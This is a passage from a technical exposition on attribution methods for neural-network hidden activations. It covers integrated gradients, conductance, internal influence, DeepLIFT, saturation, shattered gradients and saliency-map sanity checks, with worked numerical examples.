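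Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the theorem by adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that if the output never falls as activations move from their baselines towards their actual values, no score may be negative. The only methods that remain are averages over paths on which each variable moves in only one direction. The proof covers smooth functions and, with a technical condition on the paths, ReLU networks. This is still a large family of methods, and they note that single paths other than the straight line also satisfy the original axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) later offered four sets of axioms intended to single out the straight line. These conclusions depend on accepting the added axioms, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes attribution as underdetermined without further assumptions.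 Even the core axioms have a drawback, since an impossibility theorem limits what complete and linear scores can reveal about a model's behaviour.

### Three versions for a hidden layer

At least three methods apply integrated gradients to hidden activations. The simplest, defined above, uses a straight line in the layer's own activation space. The other two use a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input and track how the hidden activations change along it.

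Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, proposed internal influence, the average of ∂M/∂hⱼ over a chosen distribution of inputs. The distribution can be a single image, all images of a class, or the points on a line from a baseline. They don't multiply the average by the activation, so internal influence measures sensitivity.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed conductance, the part of the inputs' integrated gradients that flows through a given neuron. For an input x with baseline x′,

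Cⱼ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂M/∂hⱼ)(∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ) dt

Their implementation was slow enough to limit part of their testing to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a much simpler form. Move the sum inside the integral, and the chain rule turns Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ) into dhⱼ/dt, the rate at which the neuron changes as the input moves along its line. So

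Cⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂M/∂hⱼ)(dhⱼ/dt) dt

Conductance is therefore a path method on the hidden layer. Its path is the curve the layer's activations follow as the input moves in a straight line. To compute a neuron's conductance, we multiply the gradient at each step by the change in the neuron since the previous step, and add up the products.

The methods can disagree even in a network with one input x. For example, let h₁ = x, h₂ = x² and M = h₁ × h₂, and let x go from 0 to 1.

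| Method | Score of h₁ | Score of h₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, straight line in the layer | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Conductance | ⅓ | ⅔ | 1 |
| Internal influence, along the input line | ⅓ | ½ | ⅚ |
| Gradient × activation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Drop in output when set to zero alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Conductance gives h₂ more credit because h₂ rises mostly late, when h₁ is already large. The straight line in the layer passes through h₁ = h₂ = ½, but an input of ½ gives h₂ = ¼, and no input gives ½ for both. Conductance uses only combinations that some input produces.

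But the curve can double back, so conductance can give a nonzero score to an activation that is the same at the baseline and on the actual input. If h₂ is instead 4x(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, conductance gives h₁ a score of ⅔ and h₂ a score of −⅔. Yet h₂ is zero at both endpoints, so patching in its baseline value changes nothing. Integrating along the straight line in the layer gives h₂ a score of zero. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that conductance may follow a path that doubles back, and take this as a sign that non-monotone paths can be useful, but the nonzero score is a defect for a researcher who wants to know which activations account for the difference between two runs.

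Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise internal influence for getting signs wrong. If a neuron computes h = −x and the output is M = h, moving x from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1. Conductance gives −1, but internal influence gives +1. Leino and colleagues reply that completeness, on which this complaint depends, is required for attribution but needn't apply to influence. Both numbers are right, since raising h would raise the output, but h fell from 0 to −1, which lowered it.

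Internal influence did well at its inventors' goal of finding the units a network uses for a class. They took the first fully connected layer of VGG16, kept only the units with the strongest influence on one class, and tested what remained as a detector for that class. For chainsaws, recall (the share of chainsaw images recognised) rose from 14% to 71%, while keeping the most active units gave 21%. They chose the number of units after trying many, so the gain is probably overstated, but the comparison with activations is fair.

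Conductance can also be computed for part of an image. Lundstrom and colleagues summed over only the pixels in a patch to find which neurons made the attribution map highlight it. In a picture of two traffic lights, they deleted the top 1% of neurons in one convolutional layer of ResNet-152, ranked by their scores for the light on the right. The map's highlight moved to the light on the left, and the model's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996. When they instead deleted neurons ranked by their conductance for the whole image, the map became scattered.

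### When one component moves alone

Suppose we want the effect of patching a single component, with everything else in its layer fixed. Let its current value be a and its patched value a + δ. Moving only this component along a line from a to a + δ gives it an integrated gradient of

δ × ∫₀¹ M′(a + tδ) dt = M(a + δ) − M(a)

The right side is exactly the activation-patching effect Δ. For a vector such as an attention head's output, the scores of its entries add up to the patching effect of the whole head. For one component at a time, integrated gradients therefore give the same effect as patching but take more compute, because they need a backward pass at every step, whereas patching needs one forward pass.

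*IG-Lens* (2026) shows how little integration may add. It converts the hidden state after each layer of a language model directly into a probability for the next token, and draws a path from each hidden state to the next. The integrated gradient along each segment measures that layer's contribution to the probability, and the contributions add up exactly to the total change. But the paper proves that each contribution equals the probability after the layer minus the probability before it. We can therefore get the contributions by subtraction, and need integration only to split a layer's contribution among the hidden state's coordinates.

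Integrated gradients take fewer passes than patching each neuron separately because they change many neurons at once. In the earlier example of a model with 60 layers of 20,000 neurons, patching every neuron on one prompt took 1.2 million forward passes. Integrated gradients with 50 steps per layer take 3,000 forward and backward passes. EAP-IG, a method for finding circuits in language models, relies on a similar reduction. But each score measures what a neuron contributes while all the others in its layer are changing too, which is a different quantity from its patching effect.

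Integrated gradients can score an activation lower or higher than the effect of removing it alone. When x₁ = x₂ = 3, setting either input of the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4) to zero lowers its output by 2, but integrated gradients give each input only 1 because the scores must add up to the total change of 2. The opposite happens with M = min(1, h₁ + h₂) when both activations equal 1. Removing either one changes nothing because the other is enough, but integrated gradients give each ½. Because they scale both activations together, they reveal a redundancy that single patches miss. For a researcher screening for components to patch individually, the first pair of scores is too low and the second is too high.

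Dhamdhere and colleagues compared scores for filters in GoogLeNet with the drop in the class logit when they removed each filter alone. The correlation with the drop was 0.92 for gradient × activation, 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for internal influence and 0.07 for the raw activation. They call gradient × activation's lead an artefact of removing filters one at a time, but it is a real advantage for anyone who wants to know the effect of removing one filter. The test covered only the ten highest-scoring filters per image, so it can't show how many important filters a method missed.

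Filters chosen by their conductance scores told classes apart more accurately than filters chosen by the other scores. With five filters, classifiers based on conductance averaged 69% accuracy over four sets of labels, compared with 57% for gradient × activation. With twenty filters, the gap narrowed to 88% versus 84%.

Shrikumar and colleagues ran a test between these extremes. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they reset together the 10% of neurons that differed most from their baseline values, then compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. Conductance had almost exactly the same error as gradient × difference from baseline in both layers they tested, and increasing the number of steps from 10 to 100 didn't reduce it. Conductance took 564 seconds at 10 steps, while the simpler method took 14. They warn against generalising from this, because saturation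 can make the simpler method fail elsewhere. Still, the test shows that averaging the gradient doesn't guarantee a better prediction when only some of the neurons change.

### Changes of coordinates

One argument for the straight line applies to hidden layers in particular. The numbers in a residual-stream vector are coordinates along axes that often have no special meaning, and rotating those axes needn't change anything the network computes. A good method should therefore give consistent answers in any coordinates.

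Let d = h − b be the difference between the actual and baseline activations, and let ḡ be the average gradient along the line between them. In any set of perpendicular axes, the credit for the axis with unit direction u is

(u · d)(u · ḡ)

and the credits always add up to d · ḡ. If we choose one axis along d, it gets all the credit. The other axes get none, as they should, because the activations haven't changed along them.

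Other paths can fail this test. Suppose two activations, h₁ and h₂, go from 0 to 1, and the path raises h₁ first. The difference h₁ − h₂ rises to 1 and then returns to 0. If M = (h₁² − h₂²)/2, integrating along this path credits the direction of h₁ − h₂ with −½, although the activations have no net change in that direction. Requiring that such directions get zero credit, in any coordinates, is supposed to leave only the straight line. The argument relies on the claim that path methods are the only candidates, so it also needs the repair by Lundstrom and colleagues.

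I would put less weight on this property than its appeal suggests.

On a single input, all the attribution goes to the direction in which the activations moved, whatever the network has learned, and that direction differs from input to input. To learn how a network reuses a few directions across many inputs, we have to find those directions another way, such as with a sparse autoencoder, and then average their scores over a dataset. Positive and negative scores cancel in an ordinary average. A root mean square avoids this but does not preserve completeness.

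The consistency also holds only for linear changes of coordinates, since a nonlinear change bends the line. The premise doesn't suit MLP layers, where the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons are meaningful axes even when they are hard to interpret. More fundamentally, completeness may not be worth having. It makes the score depend on gradients near the baseline, where the network may behave quite differently, and someone who only wants to know the effect of removing a component can remove it.

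### Choosing a baseline

Every attribution contains the factor hᵢ − bᵢ, so an activation that equals its baseline gets zero however much the network relies on it. For example, if the baseline is a black image, the black pixels in a blackbird's feathers get zero attribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* advises choosing a baseline that has an output score near zero and contains no signal. It warns that a near-zero score alone isn't enough, because a photograph of a microscope with a tiny adversarial change can score zero for "elephant". If that photograph were the baseline, the attributions would partly describe the microscope.

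Zero is a natural baseline for a hidden layer after a ReLU, where it means that a unit detected nothing, but it has no such meaning in the residual stream. The average activation over a dataset is an alternative, but feeding one layer's average activations into the next usually doesn't produce the next layer's average. If both layers use their averages as baselines, the credit assigned at one doesn't match the credit assigned at the other.

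*LIG* (2026) deals with this mismatch inside a transformer layer by running the attention step's baseline through the attention step and using the result as the MLP's baseline. For attention, one of its options measures every token's vector against the vector of the token that receives the information. That token's contribution to itself is then zero because it is its own baseline, and a reader who saw only the scores might conclude that the token receives no information from itself. One variant fills in the missing term using a zero baseline.

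Averaging the scores over many baselines makes them depend less on any single one. The scores then add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines, which is a weaker form of completeness.

### Choosing a path

A straight line between two real activation vectors can pass through points that the network never produces on any input, such as h₁ = h₂ = ½ in the example above. Training doesn't directly constrain the gradients at those points. Leino and colleagues object to integrated gradients for this reason, and it is partly why they average over real inputs instead. Conductance avoids impossible combinations of activations, but the inputs it uses are usually artificial, such as darkened photographs.

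Researchers have proposed many other paths. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews paths that gradually sharpen a blurred image, follow a learned surface of realistic images, or take a shortest route according to the model's gradients. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes one that moves between neighbouring data points to stay near real inputs. Nearly all this work concerns inputs, where people have a sense of what a realistic point looks like. They would have to learn what a realistic point looks like in a hidden layer from data.

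Integrating along the straight line also picks up noise from stretches where the output is flat. For 2,500 ImageNet images and three classifiers, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, split the line at the point where the output had completed 90% of its rise. In Inception-v3 the split came on average 28% of the way along, so the other 72% accounted for only a tenth of the change in output. Yet the scores from that flat stretch were about 2.5 times as large overall as those from the steep part. In ResNet-50 and VGG-19 they were about 1.8 and 1.7 times as large.

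Completeness allows this because it constrains only the sum of the attributions. On a flat stretch of the path, one pixel can receive +5 and another −5 while the output stays the same. Miglani and colleagues found that when they dropped the flat stretch, the pixel ranking better predicted the effect of deleting pixels, and the scores were more stable under small changes to the image.

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, changed the path instead. At each step, their method finds the pixels with the smallest gradients, for example the lowest 10%, and moves only those towards their final values. They can also force the path through anchor points on the straight line to keep it from straying too far. On photographs, the method agreed better with human outlines of objects than ordinary integrated gradients did. On retinal scans, ordinary integrated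 gradients scored 0.833 for agreement, where 1 is perfect. The guided method scored 0.619 without anchor points and 0.863 with 20, so the best path evidently depends on the task.

Because this path depends on the output metric, the method also loses linearity. If the metric is the "Rome" logit minus the "Paris" logit, its scores needn't equal the scores for "Rome" minus the scores for "Paris".

Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, kept the straight-line path but multiplied each gradient by f′(t), the rate at which the output is changing at that point, so stretches where the output is flat contribute nothing. On ResNet-101, deleting the highest-ranked pixels first lowered the model's confidence faster than with ordinary integrated gradients (area under the curve 0.108 versus 0.181).

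The ranking improved, but the scores no longer measure contributions. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) gives the total of the scores for any weighted version, and with this weight the total is the integral of f′(t)². In the saturation example at the start of this section, the total is 2, although the output changed by only 1. Walker and colleagues state that their method keeps completeness when the output never decreases, but this example contradicts that claim.

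A linear model shows a worse problem. If M = 5h₁ − 5h₂ and both activations go from 0 to 1, the output stays at zero. The correct contributions are 5 and −5, which ordinary integrated gradients give exactly. Integrated decision gradients give zero to both because the output never changes along the path. So we can't tell from the output curve whether a flat stretch contains noise or real effects that cancel.

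### Comparing methods at the same layer

Published comparisons often apply integrated gradients to pixels and Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer. In one such comparison, by Kapishnikov and colleagues, Grad-CAM matched human-drawn outlines better on one classifier, scoring 0.776 compared with 0.629 for integrated gradients. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) argue in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that such comparisons are unfair because Grad-CAM explains only the short stretch of network after that layer.

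They tested each method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer of VGG11 and ResNet-18. Each test image was a two-by-two grid of photographs that the model had classified with at least 99% confidence. They measured the share of positive credit that fell on the photograph of the class being explained, which would be 25% if credit were spread evenly. At the input, gradient methods placed credit almost as readily outside the right photograph as inside it. At the last layer, integrated gradients and gradient × activation did about as well as Grad-CAM, so most of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage came from being applied at that layer.

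This was expected for ResNet-18. Everything after this layer is linear, so integrated gradients equal gradient × activation, which matches Grad-CAM except for the negative values that Grad-CAM drops.

A photograph elsewhere in the grid can still affect the output, so credit outside the right cell can be correct. Rao and colleagues therefore built a second version in which each photograph had its own classifier, unconnected to the other photographs. They also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners. Integrated gradients and gradient × activation placed nearly all their credit correctly at every layer, since the gradient for a disconnected photograph is zero. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the class, although only one could affect the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same failure in their modified VGG-16.

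Much of the trouble at the input was fine-grained noise. When Rao and colleagues blurred the pixel-level maps from integrated gradients on VGG11, the maps located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM did at the last layer. On ResNet-18, blurring also helped integrated gradients but not gradient × activation. The same thing happened in a VGG11 with batch normalisation, which recentres the activations between layers. Rao and colleagues suggest that the recentring scrambles the signs of individual contributions.

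## Why can an activation that matters get a score near zero?

An activation with a score near zero looks safe to ignore. But the score may be low because the output levelled off before the activation reached its actual value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy of methods for scoring inputs, illustrates this with a function that works equally well for a hidden activation:

M = 1 − exp(−5h)

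The output, 1 − exp(−5h), rises from 0 at h = 0 to 0.993 at h = 1, while its slope, 5 exp(−5h), falls from 5 to 0.034. At h = 1, gradient × activation is therefore 0.034, about 3% of the true change.

Integrated gradients give a score of 0.993 if we compute the integral exactly. In practice, the score depends on the number of steps and on where in each step we take the gradient. The formula in the previous section takes it at the end of each step, where this curve is flattest, so it always underestimates the score. Taking the gradient in the middle of each step is much more accurate here.

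| Steps | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the end of each step | 0.034 | 0.578 | 0.766 | 0.944 | 0.969 |
| Gradient in the middle of each step | 0.410 | 0.953 | 0.983 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

To get within 5% of the true change takes 50 steps with the first rule and 5 with the second.

The choice of output metric can cause saturation. Miglani and colleagues point out that explaining a class's probability p instead of its logit multiplies the gradient through that logit by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so scores shrink as the model becomes more confident. Using logits avoids this, but Miglani and colleagues measured flat stretches in the logits too.

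*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) found that saturation was widespread across the networks and inputs studied, and that whole networks could saturate as well as single neurons. But in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), integrated gradients did no better than gradient × input at choosing which pixels to erase from a handwritten digit to make a network read it as a different digit. This suggests that saturation was uncommon in that network. *Null importance* (2026) does report a benefit from integrated gradients on the same dataset, so the data alone don't determine how much saturation matters.

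### The size and direction of the error

Suppose we patch a layer's activations from a to a + δ. A Taylor expansion gives the true change in output:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher terms

Here g is the gradient at a, and g · δ is the linear estimate. H is the matrix of second derivatives, so δᵀHδ measures how the output curves along the change. The error in the linear estimate is half of δᵀHδ plus the higher-order terms. Zhang and Wang use this expansion to flag unreliable scores in language models and correct them with the curvature term.

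Higher-order terms can matter more than the curvature term. In the example, reducing h from 1 to 0 changes the output by −0.993. The linear term is −0.034 and the curvature term is −0.084, so together they miss 88% of the change. It takes nine terms to get within 5% of the actual change.

The linear estimate is too small when the slope at the current value is shallower than the average slope over the change, and too large when it is steeper. If we start at h = 0 and patch in h = 1, the estimate is 5, about five times the true change. So the same activation can look negligible or very important, depending on which of the two runs we take the gradient from. The estimate can also have the wrong sign if the output rises and then falls. For M = h(4 − h) at h = 3, gradient × activation is −6, which predicts that setting h to zero raises the output by 6, but it actually lowers the output by 3.

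*Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves that, on a sufficiently smooth model, any complete and linear method that meets the paper's sensitivity condition equals gradient × input plus a remainder. The paper suggests that these methods may share the known problems of gradient × input. That is plausible when the remainder is small, but in the example the remainder is 0.960, about 28 times the gradient × input term.

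### Redundant activations

Patching h alone would expose the error in the saturation example. If two activations are redundant, patching either one alone can also give zero, as in the earlier example

M = min(1, h₁ + h₂)

with both activations equal to 1. Both gradients are zero too, because the sum is past the limit of 1. Removing both activations lowers the output to 0, and integrated gradients give each one ½.

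These scores reveal that the activations matter, but they don't reveal the redundancy. Two other functions get the same scores when both activations equal 1:

| Output | Integrated gradients, each | Gradient × activation, each | Drop from removing one | Drop from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (h₁ + h₂)/2 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| h₁ × h₂ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(1, h₁ + h₂) | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In all three rows, gradient × activation correctly gives the effect of removing one activation. In the last row that effect is zero for each activation, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither matters. In transformers, a component that matters can also score near zero when its effects on the output along different paths cancel.

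One score per activation can't fully describe the redundant case. Removing either activation alone changes nothing, so each score must be 0, but removing both lowers the output by 1, so the scores must add up to 1. Three numbers would be enough, with 1 for each activation and −1 for their overlap when both are present. But the number of combinations doubles with each extra activation, so twenty activations have more than a million non-empty subsets, and each might need its own number.

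Ancona and colleagues turned this into a test called Sensitivity-n. A method passes for a given n if, for every set of n features, the scores of those features add up to the change in output from removing the set. Scores from removing one feature at a time pass for n = 1, and integrated gradients pass when n is the total number of features. For values in between, the researchers removed random sets of n features and measured how well the summed scores correlated with the change in output. The correlation for one-at-a-time scores fell steadily as the sets grew.

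They saw the same trade-off on an image of a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, but scoring each pixel by removing it alone did not. When they deleted pixels in order of score, the one-at-a-time ranking lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients ranking lowered it more. They suggest that the pixels in the middle mattered little individually but a lot together.

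### ReLUs that are switched off

A ReLU has a gradient of zero whenever its input is negative, whether that input is −0.01 or −100. The gradient therefore can't show how close the unit is to switching on. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives the example

M = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 2)

with both activations at zero. Both gradients are zero. If h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1 on another input, patching in both values raises the output to 2, but the linear estimate is 0. In the opposite direction the estimate is a drop of 4, twice the true drop.

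The false zeros affect activations before the switched-off ReLU. An earlier activation that acts only through that unit gets a score of zero. The unit's own output can still get a nonzero score, because the gradient with respect to that output depends only on later layers and needn't be zero, and we can multiply it by the difference from the unit's value on another input.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* also criticises integrated gradients for giving zero when the whole path stays in the flat region. That happens here if both activations go from 0 to 0.9. I don't think this is an error in the contributions, because the output stayed at zero and there was no change to divide between the activations. But neither the gradient nor its integral shows that slightly larger activations would switch the unit on. Smooth alternatives to the ReLU, such as GELU, usually leave a tiny nonzero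 gradient.

When a unit switches on, its inputs' scores can jump. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of ReLU(h − 10). Gradient × activation is 0 at h = 9.99 but 10.01 at h = 10.01, where the output is only 0.01. They saw a similar jump in a network trained on DNA sequences. Gradient × input scores were low for weak matches to a pattern and much higher above a certain match strength, but differed little among the stronger matches.

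### Shattered gradients

In a deep network, many ReLUs switch on and off as the input changes, and each switch changes the gradient. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) plotted the gradients of untrained networks at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Each network had one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers it resembled white noise, so the slope at one input was almost useless for predicting the slope at the next.

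They also proved that, for a hidden neuron L layers before the output of a plain ReLU network, the correlation between its gradients on two typical inputs is 1/2ᴸ. The gradient is a sum over all the routes to the output on which every ReLU is on. They assume that half of each layer's units are on for each input and a quarter are on for both, so the share of routes that the two inputs have in common halves with every layer. The correlation is 1/8 at three layers from the output and less than 0.001 at ten.

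Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, greatly reduce the problem. In residual networks, which use them, the correlation falls only as about 1/√L with batch normalisation, where L is the number of layers. The predicted correlation for 100 layers is about 0.1, or 0.7 if the network also scales down what each layer adds. Transformers also have skip connections, which form the residual stream, but the theorem doesn't cover attention or layer normalisation.

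These results are all for random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering. Trained networks can still have noisy gradients. Ancona and colleagues found that on Inception-v3, a trained image classifier, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a pixel raised or lowered the output. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) links this kind of noise to sharp variation in the function the network computes, especially in ReLU networks. On that account, the gradients are correct, but each describes too small a region to be useful.

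When gradients are shattered, an activation may score near zero on one input only because of where that input happens to lie. Averaging over a dataset may not help, because unrelated gradients cancel. Balduzzi and colleagues found that average gradients over batches of data shrank with depth, relative to their variance.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends SmoothGrad to counter shattering. This method adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. If we keep their signs, the average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the model. Adding more noise makes the scores more stable, but they describe the original model less precisely.

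Smoothing also helps with switched-off ReLUs. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a ReLU with an input of −0.5 switches on 31% of the time, so its average gradient is 0.31. With an input of −3, the average is 0.001, so the score reflects how far the input is below the threshold. Smoothing does little for a saturated activation. In the first example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 raises the score only from 0.034 to 0.056.

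### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in their 2017 paper, was an early answer to saturation. After comparing each neuron with its value on a reference input, it passes credit backwards, much as ordinary software passes gradients. For a weighted sum, it uses the weights. For a function of one variable, such as a ReLU, it replaces the slope with the ratio

(change in the function's output) / (change in its input)

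The Rescale rule replaces a ReLU's slope with the ratio of its change in output to its change in input, both measured from a reference. A ReLU that is off on the actual input but on for the reference has a slope of zero but a nonzero ratio, so credit can still pass through it.

In the redundant example, we can write the output as 1 − ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂). As both activations go from 0 to 1, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio of output change to input change is ½. Each activation gets a score of ½, as with integrated gradients, but the calculation takes one backward pass instead of many. The table compares the methods on this and other examples, with a baseline of zero.

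| Output | Activation scored | Drop if removed alone | Gradient × activation | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − exp(−5h), h = 1 | h | 0.993 | 0.034 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| min(1, h₁ + h₂), both 1 | Either | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| ReLU(h − 10), h = 10.01 | h | 0.01 | 10.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| min(h₁, h₂), h₁ = 1, h₂ = 3 | h₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, all three methods miss an activation whose removal would wipe out the output.

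To fix this, Shrikumar and colleagues proposed a second rule, RevealCancel. It separates the positive and negative changes that reach a neuron and measures the effect of each group with and without the other. Averaging the two effects gives each activation ½ in the last row. Their DNA network had to detect two patterns occurring together, which makes a network behave rather like a minimum. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule all sometimes gave a clearly present pattern a score of zero or less. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel never did this for that pattern. However, RevealCancel can credit noise too weak to switch a unit on, so they got cleaner results by using it only in the fully connected layer.

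Multiplication causes a different problem: the scores can fail to add up to the change in output. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximates integrated gradients well, but fails in recurrent networks that multiply activations together. Their example is the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the output rises by 4 from the baseline, but the version of DeepLIFT they analyse gives each input a score of 4, for a total of 8. Attention heads also multiply activations, so this version isn't suitable for transformers without changes.

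*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* illustrates DeepLIFT's dependence on implementation with two networks that always have the same output:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

They differ internally only when x₁ is below 1, and then both outputs are zero. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both outputs are 1. The Rescale rule gives these scores:

| Network | Ratio at the inner ReLU for x₁ | Ratio at the outer ReLU | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
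|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | ½ | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| g | ⅔ | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. The chain rule holds for gradients, so rewriting a function doesn't change them. It doesn't always hold for the ratios of differences when several activations change at once. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule as implementation-independent in one table, but this example contradicts that.

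This drawback is less serious for someone studying the hidden activations of one trained network, because they want to explain its implementation as part of their work. But f and g differ only in whether the network subtracts 1 before or after a ReLU, and that difference doubles the size of the score for x₂.

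## Do attributions depend on what the network has learned?

An attribution should depend on what the network has learned, but an attribution map can look sensible even when it doesn't. An edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, can outline a bird using only the photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that such outlines closely resembled the maps from some popular attribution methods. They proposed two tests, one that replaces the network's weights with random numbers and another that trains the network on shuffled labels. A map that explains what the network learned should change in both tests.

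### Random weights and shuffled labels

To randomise the weights, they reset the output layer and recomputed the map, then reset the layer below as well, and so on down to the input. They also reset one layer at a time, keeping the others as trained. For photographs, they used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and reset it in 17 steps. They also trained and tested two smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST).

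For the other test, they shuffled the training labels of the two smaller datasets and trained networks on them until the networks got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. A network can do this only by memorising, and on new images these networks did no better than guessing.

They compared maps using the rank correlations of the signed scores and of their absolute values, a measure of edge directions, and structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. When they compared gradient maps with random noise, all four measures were within 0.002 of zero, so a clearly positive value means two maps have something in common.

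Ordinary gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which changes how gradients pass backwards through ReLUs, failed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM heatmap, also failed. Their maps didn't change no matter how much of the network was random. For an X-ray used to estimate a child's age, the guided maps from a trained Inception v4 and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable.

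In maps from gradient × input and integrated gradients, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 had become random, and the absolute values of the scores stayed highly correlated with those from the trained network. But the correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, so the maps no longer matched on which parts of the bird counted for the class and which counted against it.

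Some of these verdicts are less clear than they first seemed. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code had kept the guided maps identical when early layers were randomized. In their own experiments, the guided maps still did not change when the last layer was randomized, so the failure is real but smaller than first reported. Grad-CAM's pass depends on how similarity is measured. By SSIM on Inception v3, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

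### Why the outline survives random weights

Gradient × input is zero wherever the input is zero, whatever the weights. Suppose a strip of four pixels has a pen stroke on the last two:

| Pixel | Input | Trained gradient | Trained score | Random gradient | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |

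Both sets of scores pick out the stroke, although their signs are opposite.

Something similar happens when no input is exactly zero. If we ignore signs, the logarithm of a score is the logarithm of the input plus the logarithm of the gradient. Let these two parts have variances Vₓ and V_g across the pixels. If the trained and random gradients vary equally and are unrelated to each other and to the input, the correlation between the two sets of log scores is

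Vₓ / (Vₓ + V_g)

When the two variances are equal, the correlation is ½, even though the gradients are unrelated. The signed scores are uncorrelated if the random gradients average zero. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random vectors and found that the image dominated the product, especially when most of its pixels were zero.

Integrated gradients contain a similar factor, the input minus its baseline. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed this factor in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. On an Inception network, the resulting maps looked random once the top three layers were randomized, and their SSIM with the original map was almost half that of maps that kept the factor.

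On text, the factor made little difference. They used BERT, an early transformer, fine-tuned to classify sentiment. When they randomized its weights, both versions of the scores changed, and the median similarity to the original scores was near zero. Their explanation is that a word's score is a sum over the entries of its embedding vector, which have no visible outline, and that positive and negative terms in the sum cancel.

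They recommend comparing maps with and without the factor, which takes little computation and shows how much of a map comes from the image. But removing the factor doesn't repair the method, because the map then measures sensitivity instead of contribution. A pixel that equals its baseline contributes nothing, whether the network is trained or random.

Convolution can produce outlines even without this factor. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter, then a ReLU, and sums the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units that use the pixel are active. In a uniform area, every pixel has the same pattern of active units and therefore the same gradient, so the edges stand out.

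### Why guided backpropagation fails

Ordinary backpropagation passes a gradient back through a ReLU if the unit is on. Guided backpropagation also requires the gradient arriving from above to be positive, which makes much cleaner pictures. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained why in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, for a network with one layer of random filters, a ReLU and a linear output.

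Each filter w responds to a small patch of the image, y, and is on if w · y is positive. The filters that are on all point at least slightly towards y, and their components in other directions cancel on average. If the filter weights are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation c, the average over all filters, counting those that are off as zero, is

(c/√(2π)) × y/‖y‖

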